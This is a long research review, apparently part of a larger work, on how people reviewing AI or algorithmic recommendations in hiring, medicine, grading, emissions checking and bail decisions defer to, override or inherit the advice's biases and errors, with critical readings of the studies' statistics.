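The experiment shows that German professionals continued to favour Germans when advised by an AI that took no account of nationality. They could do this by ignoring its advice, so they did not need to use it in a biased way.

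Ignoring the advice lowered the bankers' scores. Bankers with the generic AI received an average of 110 points from each chosen applicant and would have received 120 by always following it. With the fair AI, they received 107 and would have received 115. The gains from following the advice may be overstated, since the researchers had trained the AIs on the same pool of applicants. Even so, professionals working without an AI did no better than chance, which suggests that participants had little reason to trust their own judgement over the advice. They may not have known this, because they received no feedback on their choices.

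Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest some reasons. They thought they were better than an AI at weighing the particulars of a case, and doubted that software could assess "soft" qualities such as performance in an interview. They wanted to know whether earlier recommendations had turned out well, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override one. Some would have welcomed explanations from the AI because these could reassure them that a decision they had already made was right.

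They also generally put their employer's interests first. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy. One asked whose perspective to take, and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." A reviewer who thinks this way may recognise discrimination and still let it stand. The 13 were volunteers, so their reasons may not be typical. But human oversight is a weak protection against discrimination if overseers don't see preventing it as their job.

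### Choosing between equally good applicants

People followed biased recommendations far more closely in an American hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five men's CVs and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated race. The researchers gave the four qualified men work histories that earlier raters had scored similarly for quality.

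Participants completed the first round without an AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that favoured neither group, favoured one group moderately or always favoured one group. The moderate bias copied the rates at which real language models preferred White applicants, or reversed them. The researchers excluded rounds in which a participant chose the unqualified man, so in every remaining round the participant had one or two White men among their three choices. The table shows how often White men were the majority, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

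| The AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Favoured White men moderately (in 74% and 77% of cases) | 75% | 70% |
| Favoured other men moderately (White men in 26% and 24%) | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured White men | 90% | 85% |
| Always favoured other men | 9% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants reproduced its preferences with no significant difference. When it was severely biased, they agreed with it in 85% to 91% of rounds.

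Participants had to pick three of the four qualified men, so they always chose at least one who was not White, and the 90% figure is not the share of chosen men who were White. Without an AI, a qualified applicant had roughly a 75% chance of an interview, whatever his race. When the AI always favoured White men for a high-status job, the chance rose to about 95% for a White applicant and fell to about 55% for an equally qualified applicant from the other group.

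The equal qualifications also help explain why participants followed the AI so closely. Someone who has to reject one of four applicants who seem equally good loses nothing by letting the AI choose. The Dutch participants, by contrast, would have had to ignore a good written evaluation to follow the low score, and most refused. The result from Wilson and colleagues therefore applies best to close calls, which are common when employers screen many similar CVs. It doesn't show that people would follow a biased AI in rejecting an obviously better applicant.

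Participants had little chance to discover the bias over time, because each of them saw a severely biased set of recommendations only once. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach on German and Turkish applicants, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

### Stereotypes and implicit-association tests

The American experiment also directly tests selective adherence. A common stereotype in the United States links White people with high-status jobs and other groups with low-status ones. If people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, they should have agreed more often with an AI that always recommended White men as construction managers than with one that always recommended them as housekeepers.

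Participants followed severely biased recommendations about equally often whether the bias fitted or contradicted racial stereotypes about status. They agreed in 90% of rounds for high-status jobs and 86% for low-status jobs when it fitted the stereotype, and in 91% and 85% when it contradicted it. On average, participants associated White people with high status and competence much more strongly than they did Black or Hispanic people, but these associations did not noticeably affect their choices, with or without an AI. Participants in this experiment did not have to share the AI's bias to reproduce it, so automation bias or tie-breaking explains the result better than confirmation bias does.

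Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that fitted the stereotype changed choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias that contradicted it changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people more easily recognise a familiar kind of discrimination. The result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, training that uses only familiar examples could leave reviewers unprepared for an AI with unexpected biases.

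All participants also took an implicit-association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when two categories share a key. Someone who is faster when "White" shares a key with "high status" is presumed to associate the two. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants took the test before the hiring task in half the conditions and after it in the other half.

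Participants made less stereotypical choices when they took the test first. For high-status jobs, for instance, their preference for Black applicants was about 13% higher. Wilson and colleagues suggest this could make reviewers more resilient to biased AI, but their statistics support a more modest claim. The order of the tasks changed the overall difference between high- and low-status jobs (p = .006), although none of the individual comparisons was significant. The effect was also averaged across all the conditions, including the one without an AI, so it doesn't show that the test weakened the AI's influence.

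People's scores on the test did not predict their choices either. If taking the test helped, it may have done so by reminding them of racial stereotypes rather than by revealing anything about their own minds. It may also have alerted them to what the researchers were studying. Since everyone did both tasks in one session, the experiment can't show whether any benefit would last even a day, let alone months of screening applicants.

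### Passing bias on, restoring it and reducing it

Whether human review makes discrimination better or worse depends partly on what would happen without it. The measure of influence from Green and Chen can be rearranged to show why. If w is the influence of the advice, then

reviewed rate = unaided rate + w × (algorithm's rate − unaided rate)

In a hypothetical example, reviewers left alone choose the man in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a fair algorithm chooses him in 50%, and a biased one in 90%. If the advice has an influence of 0.8, it moves reviewers 80% of the way from their own rate to the algorithm's, so they choose the man in 52% of pairs with the fair algorithm and 84% with the biased one. If its influence is only 0.1, the figures are 59% and 63%. Reviewers therefore pass on an algorithm's bias when they rely heavily on its advice and restore their own when they mostly ignore it.

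By this measure, severely biased recommendations had an influence of about 0.7 to 0.8 in the American hiring experiment. In the European experiment, the strongest recommendations had an influence of about 0.1, assuming professionals would otherwise have chosen evenly. The experiments differ in many ways, including their participants, payments and how similar the applicants were, so the difference in influence doesn't show that professionals are harder to influence than lay people.

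Reviewers can avoid the trade-off only by giving a fair algorithm more influence than a biased one. The European professionals followed both equally, even though the researchers had told them which kind of AI they had. Most reviewers would have to work out for themselves whether an algorithm discriminates, and a handful of cases would rarely be enough to tell.

Selective adherence adds a different problem because the advice then influences decisions about some groups more than others. Even reviewers who would treat two groups equally on their own could treat them unequally after consulting a fair algorithm. Green and Chen found this kind of pattern among lay people. In the second Dutch study, people followed the same low score at different rates for different groups. But every participant saw a score, so we can't tell whether the advice created that gap or failed to remove it.

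Reviewers can also reduce the effect of an algorithm's bias without intending to. The European professionals followed so little of the generic AI's advice that they must have weakened the effect of its strong bias toward men.

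## Experiments in which reviewers defer to the AI's answer

The police officers and mental-health professionals who trusted contradictory advice less had already formed their own judgement. A reviewer who faces an unfamiliar case may not have one, and the AI's answer then becomes their first belief about it. Starting from that answer is sensible. If a reviewer has no idea which of two answers is right, and the AI is right 75% of the time, the reviewer should be 75% sure of the AI's answer.

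After adopting the AI's answer as a working hypothesis, a reviewer can show confirmation bias by looking for evidence that supports it and explaining away evidence that doesn't. In Rabin and Schrag's model of first impressions, the AI's output would be the first signal.

Confirmation bias and automation bias look the same in their outcome, since the reviewer accepts the AI's answer in both cases. But a reviewer with confirmation bias may check the answer and become more convinced of it, whereas one who simply defers has no reason to become surer.

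### Checking an answer and becoming surer of it

*Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people checked an AI's answers. Scalable oversight is the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read an answer and supporting argument from OpenAI's GPT-4. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (its actual accuracy was 75%). They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

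Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. In an argument about a Lojban sentence, for example, GPT-4 could translate most of the words correctly and still choose the wrong sentence.

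Someone who weighs evidence correctly may become more confident in a particular wrong answer through bad luck, but their confidence should fall on average across many wrong answers. The rise in confidence therefore suggests that something misled the participants, though not necessarily confirmation bias. GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where the most accessible web pages are also misleading. In that case, participants mistook the AI and the web for independent sources when they shared an error.

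To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare people who investigated the same questions with and without the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues recruited only ten people to work without the answers. These ten were right 73% of the time, about the same as the participants who saw GPT-4's answers (73% to 74%), but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Most people who saw the AI's answers scored close to its accuracy of 75%, which they could have matched by accepting every answer without doing some 16 hours of research.

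In an earlier study by the same team, 192 people each talked to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about four such questions. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. They showed some ability to recognise its mistakes, since the conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by an average of about 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

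In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer although the model's original answer had been wrong. They usually noticed contradictions in the chatbot's replies or pieced its replies together, but in 20 cases the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. These routes would not help much with a model that was consistently wrong. Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

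### Learning from patients the AI has labelled

Reviewers can also collect one-sided evidence through their own decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 invented patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

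In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The physicians treated 89% of the patients with the high-sensitivity label and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the labeled patients and 51 for the others. The researchers took 50, the difference between the two recovery rates, as the correct rating for both groups.

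In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians still rated it at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. The table, calculated from the published treatment rates, shows roughly what an average physician would have seen.

| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 23 | 11 |
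| Treated patients who recovered | 16 | 8 |
| Untreated patients | 7 | 19 |
| Untreated patients who recovered | 5 | 13 |

A physician who remembered only successful treatments would recall twice as many in the high-sensitivity group, simply because they had treated twice as many of those patients. This resembles the one-sided testing that Nickerson described. To judge the drug, the physicians needed to know how often patients recovered without it, but they left few high-sensitivity patients untreated.

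The ratings for high-sensitivity patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have ignored the untreated patients, or thought "effectiveness" meant the recovery rate among treated patients. By that measure, they rated the drug correctly for the high-sensitivity group and too low for the other group.

The physicians' belief in the labels was easier to defend than their belief in the useless drug. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance could make the two recovery rates differ by up to about 28 percentage points, so the results couldn't rule out a real difference as large as the one the physicians reported. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated. Chance could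 make the two recovery rates differ by about 23 points, but ratings of 68 and 47 imply a much larger benefit from the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have sensibly deferred to the only guidance they had about an unknown disease. Nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The result may also not depend on AI, since the same team had found the same pattern among lay people whose labels did not come explicitly from an AI.

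### Errors that outlast the AI

Switching off an AI doesn't remove a rule that a reviewer has learned from its recommendations. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports earlier experiments that tested this with students and online volunteers. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each showed a disease. Half had to call a sample positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and the other half if it had more light cells. The simulated AI was right except on samples with a 40/60 split, which it always got wrong.

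In the second experiment, people using the AI misclassified 35% of those samples, while people working alone misclassified 6%. After the AI was removed, the people who had used it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for those who had always worked alone. In the third experiment, removing the AI lowered the error rate only from 37% to 33%, although about four in five participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

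Participants also carried the error over to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. Those who had already worked with the AI classified an average of 3.7 of five such samples in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 among those who had not yet used it. An AI that calls samples positive when only 40% of their cells are dark is in effect using a lower threshold than the one in the instructions. Participants may have learned that threshold from the AI and applied it to the new samples, which wouldn't require them to have sought evidence for the AI's answers.

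*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that people acquired less of an AI's bias when they were warned.

### Does it matter that the answer comes from an AI?

People also defer to other people, so researchers need to compare identical advice from a person and from an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such a comparison with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher reviewed one marked exercise, with a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 out of 10 for four correct answers and 2 for one, but the mark shown was always 5. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and the teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

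| | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair mark 8, so the 5 was harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Fair mark 2, so the 5 was generous | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the error that remained after review was 22% larger if teachers thought the mark came from an AI. That figure is adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both differences are small compared with the original error of three points. About half of that error remained after review under either label, even though the teachers could work out the fair mark from the list.

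When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two scenarios in a combined analysis. If the two published estimates are treated as independent, the difference is 0.41 points, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.96, which includes zero.

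To explain the result for harsh marks, the researchers asked teachers to rate the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and other qualities. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor, they attributed 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap.

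The analysis is weak evidence about what the teachers were thinking. They rated the grader's ability after entering their own mark, and may have rated it higher because they had left its mark alone. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the ratings. It says teachers corrected the AI's harsh mark less because they thought the AI was more competent than a colleague, but elsewhere it reports that they rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both scenarios. If they did, the calculated effect would mean that teachers corrected less when they thought the grader was less able, the opposite of the paper's explanation.

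Another possibility is that teachers expect a machine to mark strictly. The result would then reflect this expectation rather than general deference to AI. To test this, researchers would have to ask teachers beforehand how strictly they expect an AI to mark.

*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. They were given guidance that was wrong half the time and was attributed to either an AI or other people. Participants agreed with the AI's guidance on 48 faces and with the human guidance on 47, which was not a significant difference.

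Participants agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the incorrect guidance, which Pearson and colleagues interpret as strategic use of it. But people who judged such faces without guidance in an earlier study were right about 67% of the time, so they would have agreed with about 67% of the correct guidance and 33% of the incorrect guidance without seeing it. Compared with that baseline, the guidance increased agreement by about nine percentage points when it was right and ten when it was wrong. Participants were apparently no better at recognising when to follow it, and their overall accuracy was 66%.

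### Do attitudes to AI predict deference?

If a favourable opinion of AI makes people accept its mistakes, employers might want to know what reviewers think of it before assigning them the work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's answers, and they assessed participants on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

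A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate, though sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and the association remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways that affected their performance.

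The test also favoured suspicious reviewers, because four of the seven figures were wrong. For example, a sceptic who rejected 70% of wrong figures and 30% of right ones would judge 70% of figures correctly, however many were wrong. A more trusting reviewer who rejected 60% of wrong figures and 20% of right ones would judge 69% correctly in this test, but 78% if only one figure in ten were wrong. Hiring sceptics to supervise a fairly accurate system could therefore lower accuracy, though it might be worthwhile if missed errors did much more harm than false alarms.

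Other experiments give mixed support. In the face experiment, people who were less negative about AI were worse at distinguishing real faces from synthetic ones. This association was significant among those who received AI guidance but not among those who received human guidance, which does not establish that the two groups differed. Participants also answered the questions about AI after finishing the task. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of the system's reliability significantly predicted how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions.

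The results may differ because people checking emissions figures could compare every answer with the table, so a sceptic could look for errors. The physicians knew nothing about a new patient except the AI's label, so even if they distrusted it, they would not have known whom to treat, at least until they had seen enough recoveries.

Reviewers' general attitudes to AI may also differ from how they act in a particular case. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5) and considered it slightly unethical, but they still corrected the harsh mark less when it came from an AI. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn, however, that the evidence for differences between groups is uncertain.

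### When people change recommendations they should have kept

Deferring less would not necessarily make people more accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants read 20 short profiles and chose to get recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were equally accurate, and their recommendations for any student differed by no more than two percentile points. Some participants had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

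Participants who could adjust the recommendation did so 63% of the time. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for participants who had to submit the recommendation (p = 0.04). Yet they rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not adjust the recommendation.

The reviewers were also less likely to adjust the worst recommendations, those at least 26 points from the student's true rank. They changed 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they made a change, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 points on average and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake".

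But the participants could not tell which recommendations were furthest off, because they read the same profile that the model used and received no feedback. If a student's score was very different from what the profile suggested, both the model and the reviewer would predict it badly. Reviewers could do better if they had information the model lacked, such as a teacher's knowledge that the student had been ill before the test.

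Participants were about as likely to adjust the model's recommendation as another person's, but when they did adjust one, they changed the model's slightly less. They also preferred the model's recommendations, choosing them 66% of the time when they had to submit a recommendation unchanged. The option to adjust raised this by seven percentage points. Letting people override an algorithm may therefore make them more willing to use it without making its results more accurate.

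### What decides between deference and prior belief

Expertise makes a reviewer more likely to have a view to defend. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

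| Radiologists' experience | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The drop from the first column to the second overstates the harm from bad advice, because the correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, however, experts gave up right answers about as often as non-experts when the AI contradicted them.

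Reviewers tend to defer to the AI on difficult cases because they have little to compare its answer with when they can't work out their own. People checking the emissions figures caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so some people might have made the same mistakes alone. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes a similar result in pathology, where an AI improved performance overall but led readers to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

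People can also defer on easy cases. The teachers had a list of correct answers, and people judging the tissue samples without the AI rarely made mistakes. The AI's errors in the tissue experiment were on samples with a narrow 40/60 split. People made almost no errors on samples with a 60/40 split, which were just as close but which the AI classified correctly. Most of the mistakes must therefore have been caused by the wrong recommendations rather than the narrow split.

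It matters whether reviewers see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement, because a reviewer who judges first already has a belief when the answer appears. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI. The AI's mistakes influenced people more when they saw its output before making their own judgement.

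In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, practising without the AI beforehand did not protect people from deferring to it. Participants who began without the AI misclassified 7% of the critical samples, but their error rate rose to 37% when the AI appeared, the same as for people who had used it from the start. They knew how to do the task, but unlike reviewers who answer each case first, they had no answer of their own to the new sample when they saw the AI's.

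A reviewer's first impression of the AI seems to matter less than one might expect. In an experiment where people checked emissions figures, the AI's first three answers were all right for half of them and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven answers. They may have judged each figure afresh, or already had firm opinions about AI. Nobody told them whether their own answers were correct, so some may also have missed the early errors and had no reason to trust the AI less.

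Reviewers also defer more when disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer figures than those who only had to click "incorrect", so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was no lower (68% against 66%, a difference that disappeared in the fuller analysis). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no significant effect.

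At work, overriding an algorithm can bring blame as well as extra effort. If a reviewer expects twice as much blame for wrongly overriding the algorithm as for wrongly accepting its answer, they minimise their expected blame by overriding only when they are more than two-thirds sure they are right. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was right 80% of the time and disagreed with a 70%-accurate algorithm had a 63% chance of being right. That reviewer would minimise expected blame by accepting the algorithm's answer, even though their own answer was more likely to be correct. Their employer would then record an agreement, although the reviewer still thought the algorithm was wrong.

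## Records of deployed systems: courts, child welfare and recruitment

Courts, child-protection agencies and recruiters keep records of what an algorithm recommended and what the reviewer then did. These records cover decisions about real people, often over several years, whereas most experiments use invented cases and short sessions. But nobody designed the records for research, and they leave out some of what the reviewer knew and much of what happened afterwards.

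A call screener who hears a neighbour describe a child's bruises may send an investigator despite a low risk score. If the file contains only the score and the decision, a sensible override looks unfounded. Records often lack the outcome too. For example, a defendant jailed before trial can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to detain them.

### Override rates and missing outcomes

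Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 defendants and detaining the other 20. Two judges see the same 100 defendants. Each judge detains ten people the algorithm recommended releasing and releases ten it recommended detaining. Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest.

| Invented example | Algorithm alone | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 80 | 80 | 80 |
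| Misconduct prevented by detaining ten people against the advice | – | 5 | 1 |
| Misconduct by the ten people released against the advice | – | 1 | 4 |
| Total misconduct | 12 | 8 | 15 |

Judge A and Judge B both had an override rate of 20%, but Judge A's overrides cut misconduct by a third and Judge B's raised it by a quarter.

A researcher would see only part of the table. Judge B's file would record 11 cases of misconduct among the 70 people whom the algorithm would also have released, and 4 among the ten released against its advice, for a total of 15. It would not record what the ten people detained against the advice would have done if released. The algorithm's total could therefore have been anywhere from 11, if none of them had committed misconduct, to 21, if all ten had, so the researcher could not tell whether Judge B did better or worse than the algorithm.

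### How bail judges compare with the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The judges receive a report with risk scores for missing court and for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They usually decide from this report, before a video hearing that lasts less than five minutes. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct.

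The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

The court runs day and night with a rota of judges, so chance largely determines which judge handles a defendant arrested at a given time and place. Judges on comparable shifts therefore see similar defendants on average, and one judge's records can help supply outcomes missing from another's. If a very lenient judge released everyone with a low score, those records would show how often low-scoring defendants commit misconduct, including the kind whom stricter judges keep in jail.

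Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated. For defendants at or below a given risk score, they plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate. They then fitted a straight line and extended it to 100% release. For example, if judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct in 12% of releases, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, the line reaches 14% at 100% release.

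Repeating this for a series of scores gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate in the judges' range. The researchers could then compare each judge with a version of the algorithm that released the same share of people:

effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Using the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them has an effect of zero. A positive effect means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

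Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (95% confidence interval roughly 78% to 100%), and 10% did better. On average, the overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The comparison with chance is less certain. Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, but the extrapolated rate if they had released everyone is 14.7%. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, this implies that about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those they released. However, the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 21%. The share of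 judges who did worse than chance is also uncertain, with an interval from roughly 42% to 97%.

The main result depends on the near-random assignment of judges. If the researchers had made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each score and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%.

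Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society also gave a similar result, so the judges were probably not just concentrating on the most serious crimes. But the records count arrests rather than crimes, so a judge who correctly expects the police to arrest some innocent people would look less accurate than an algorithm that predicts those arrests.

The overrides also affected fairness. Angelova and colleagues estimated how often each judge released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap in release rates than the algorithm would have had. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have a smaller gap, although they did not eliminate it.

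### What distinguished the better judges

The researchers compared "high-skill" judges with "low-skill" ones. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability of that judge doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the group can include judges who probably did worse. On average, though, high-skill judges lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while low-skill judges raised it by 3.5. These averages imply that the high-skill group heard roughly a fifth of the cases.

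The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal histories, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. Judges' performance relative to the algorithm persisted over time. When a judge's first set of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in the second set was on average 0.69 points above it. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to determine which judges should keep the power to override.

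High-skill and low-skill judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's usual decisions from the facts the algorithm used. The two models performed almost equally well, but the high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose reports listed aggravating factors, though both predicted misconduct. They also set money bail about ten percentage points more often for people with the same risk score. High-skill judges more often ordered supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, or no contact with a victim.

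Some of these differences may have little to do with judging risk. The study counts people who can't pay their bail as detained, so when a judge doesn't know what a defendant can afford, detention depends partly on how much money the defendant has. Conditions such as drug treatment might also prevent misconduct, so a judge who orders treatment could have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release.

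Years of experience, political affiliation, gender and race did not significantly predict which group a judge belonged to. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, with a confidence interval from roughly 1 to 48 points. That was the only significant result among several characteristics, so it could easily be due to chance.

The judges' response to bad news better indicates how beliefs might affect overrides. After hearing the case of a defendant accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges released unrelated defendants 5.4 percentage points less often over their next four shifts. The drop was 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 for white ones, and it mainly affected people whom the algorithm recommended releasing.

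One defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, so the judges were probably overreacting. The racial difference shows that they overrode the algorithm unequally, and it fits a stereotype linking non-white people to violent crime. But the judges might also have feared public criticism more in some cases than in others. The drop appeared among low-skill judges (5.6 points) and not among high-skill ones, though the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance if the two estimates are independent.

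Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how much various factors mattered when they set money bail. High-skill judges were less likely to weigh demographic factors, particularly race, and more likely to weigh mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These answers fit the court data, but the sample is small, and judges may not know or admit what influences them.

### Kentucky: a recommendation that judges mostly declined

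In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The assessment recommended against money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. A brief by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for these defendants rose from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of four.

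Stevenson's fuller study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the changes in bail-setting faded as judges returned to their old habits. It also found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the reform than other judges did. After allowing for different trends in different courts, Stevenson found no remaining effect of the reform on racial disparities in detention.

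Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. Kentucky already calculated risk levels before June 2011, and judges appear to have used them in about 80% of cases, but the recommendations were new. Among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, the recommendations raised the share who received bail without a money condition by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16%.

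The effect also appeared in cases where judges already knew that the defendant was low-risk. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges, because its designers would take some of the blame for a bad outcome.

Albright's earlier work on the reform also found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white ones, a finding discussed in *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal. In a later analysis, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail.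 If judges had always followed the recommendations, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

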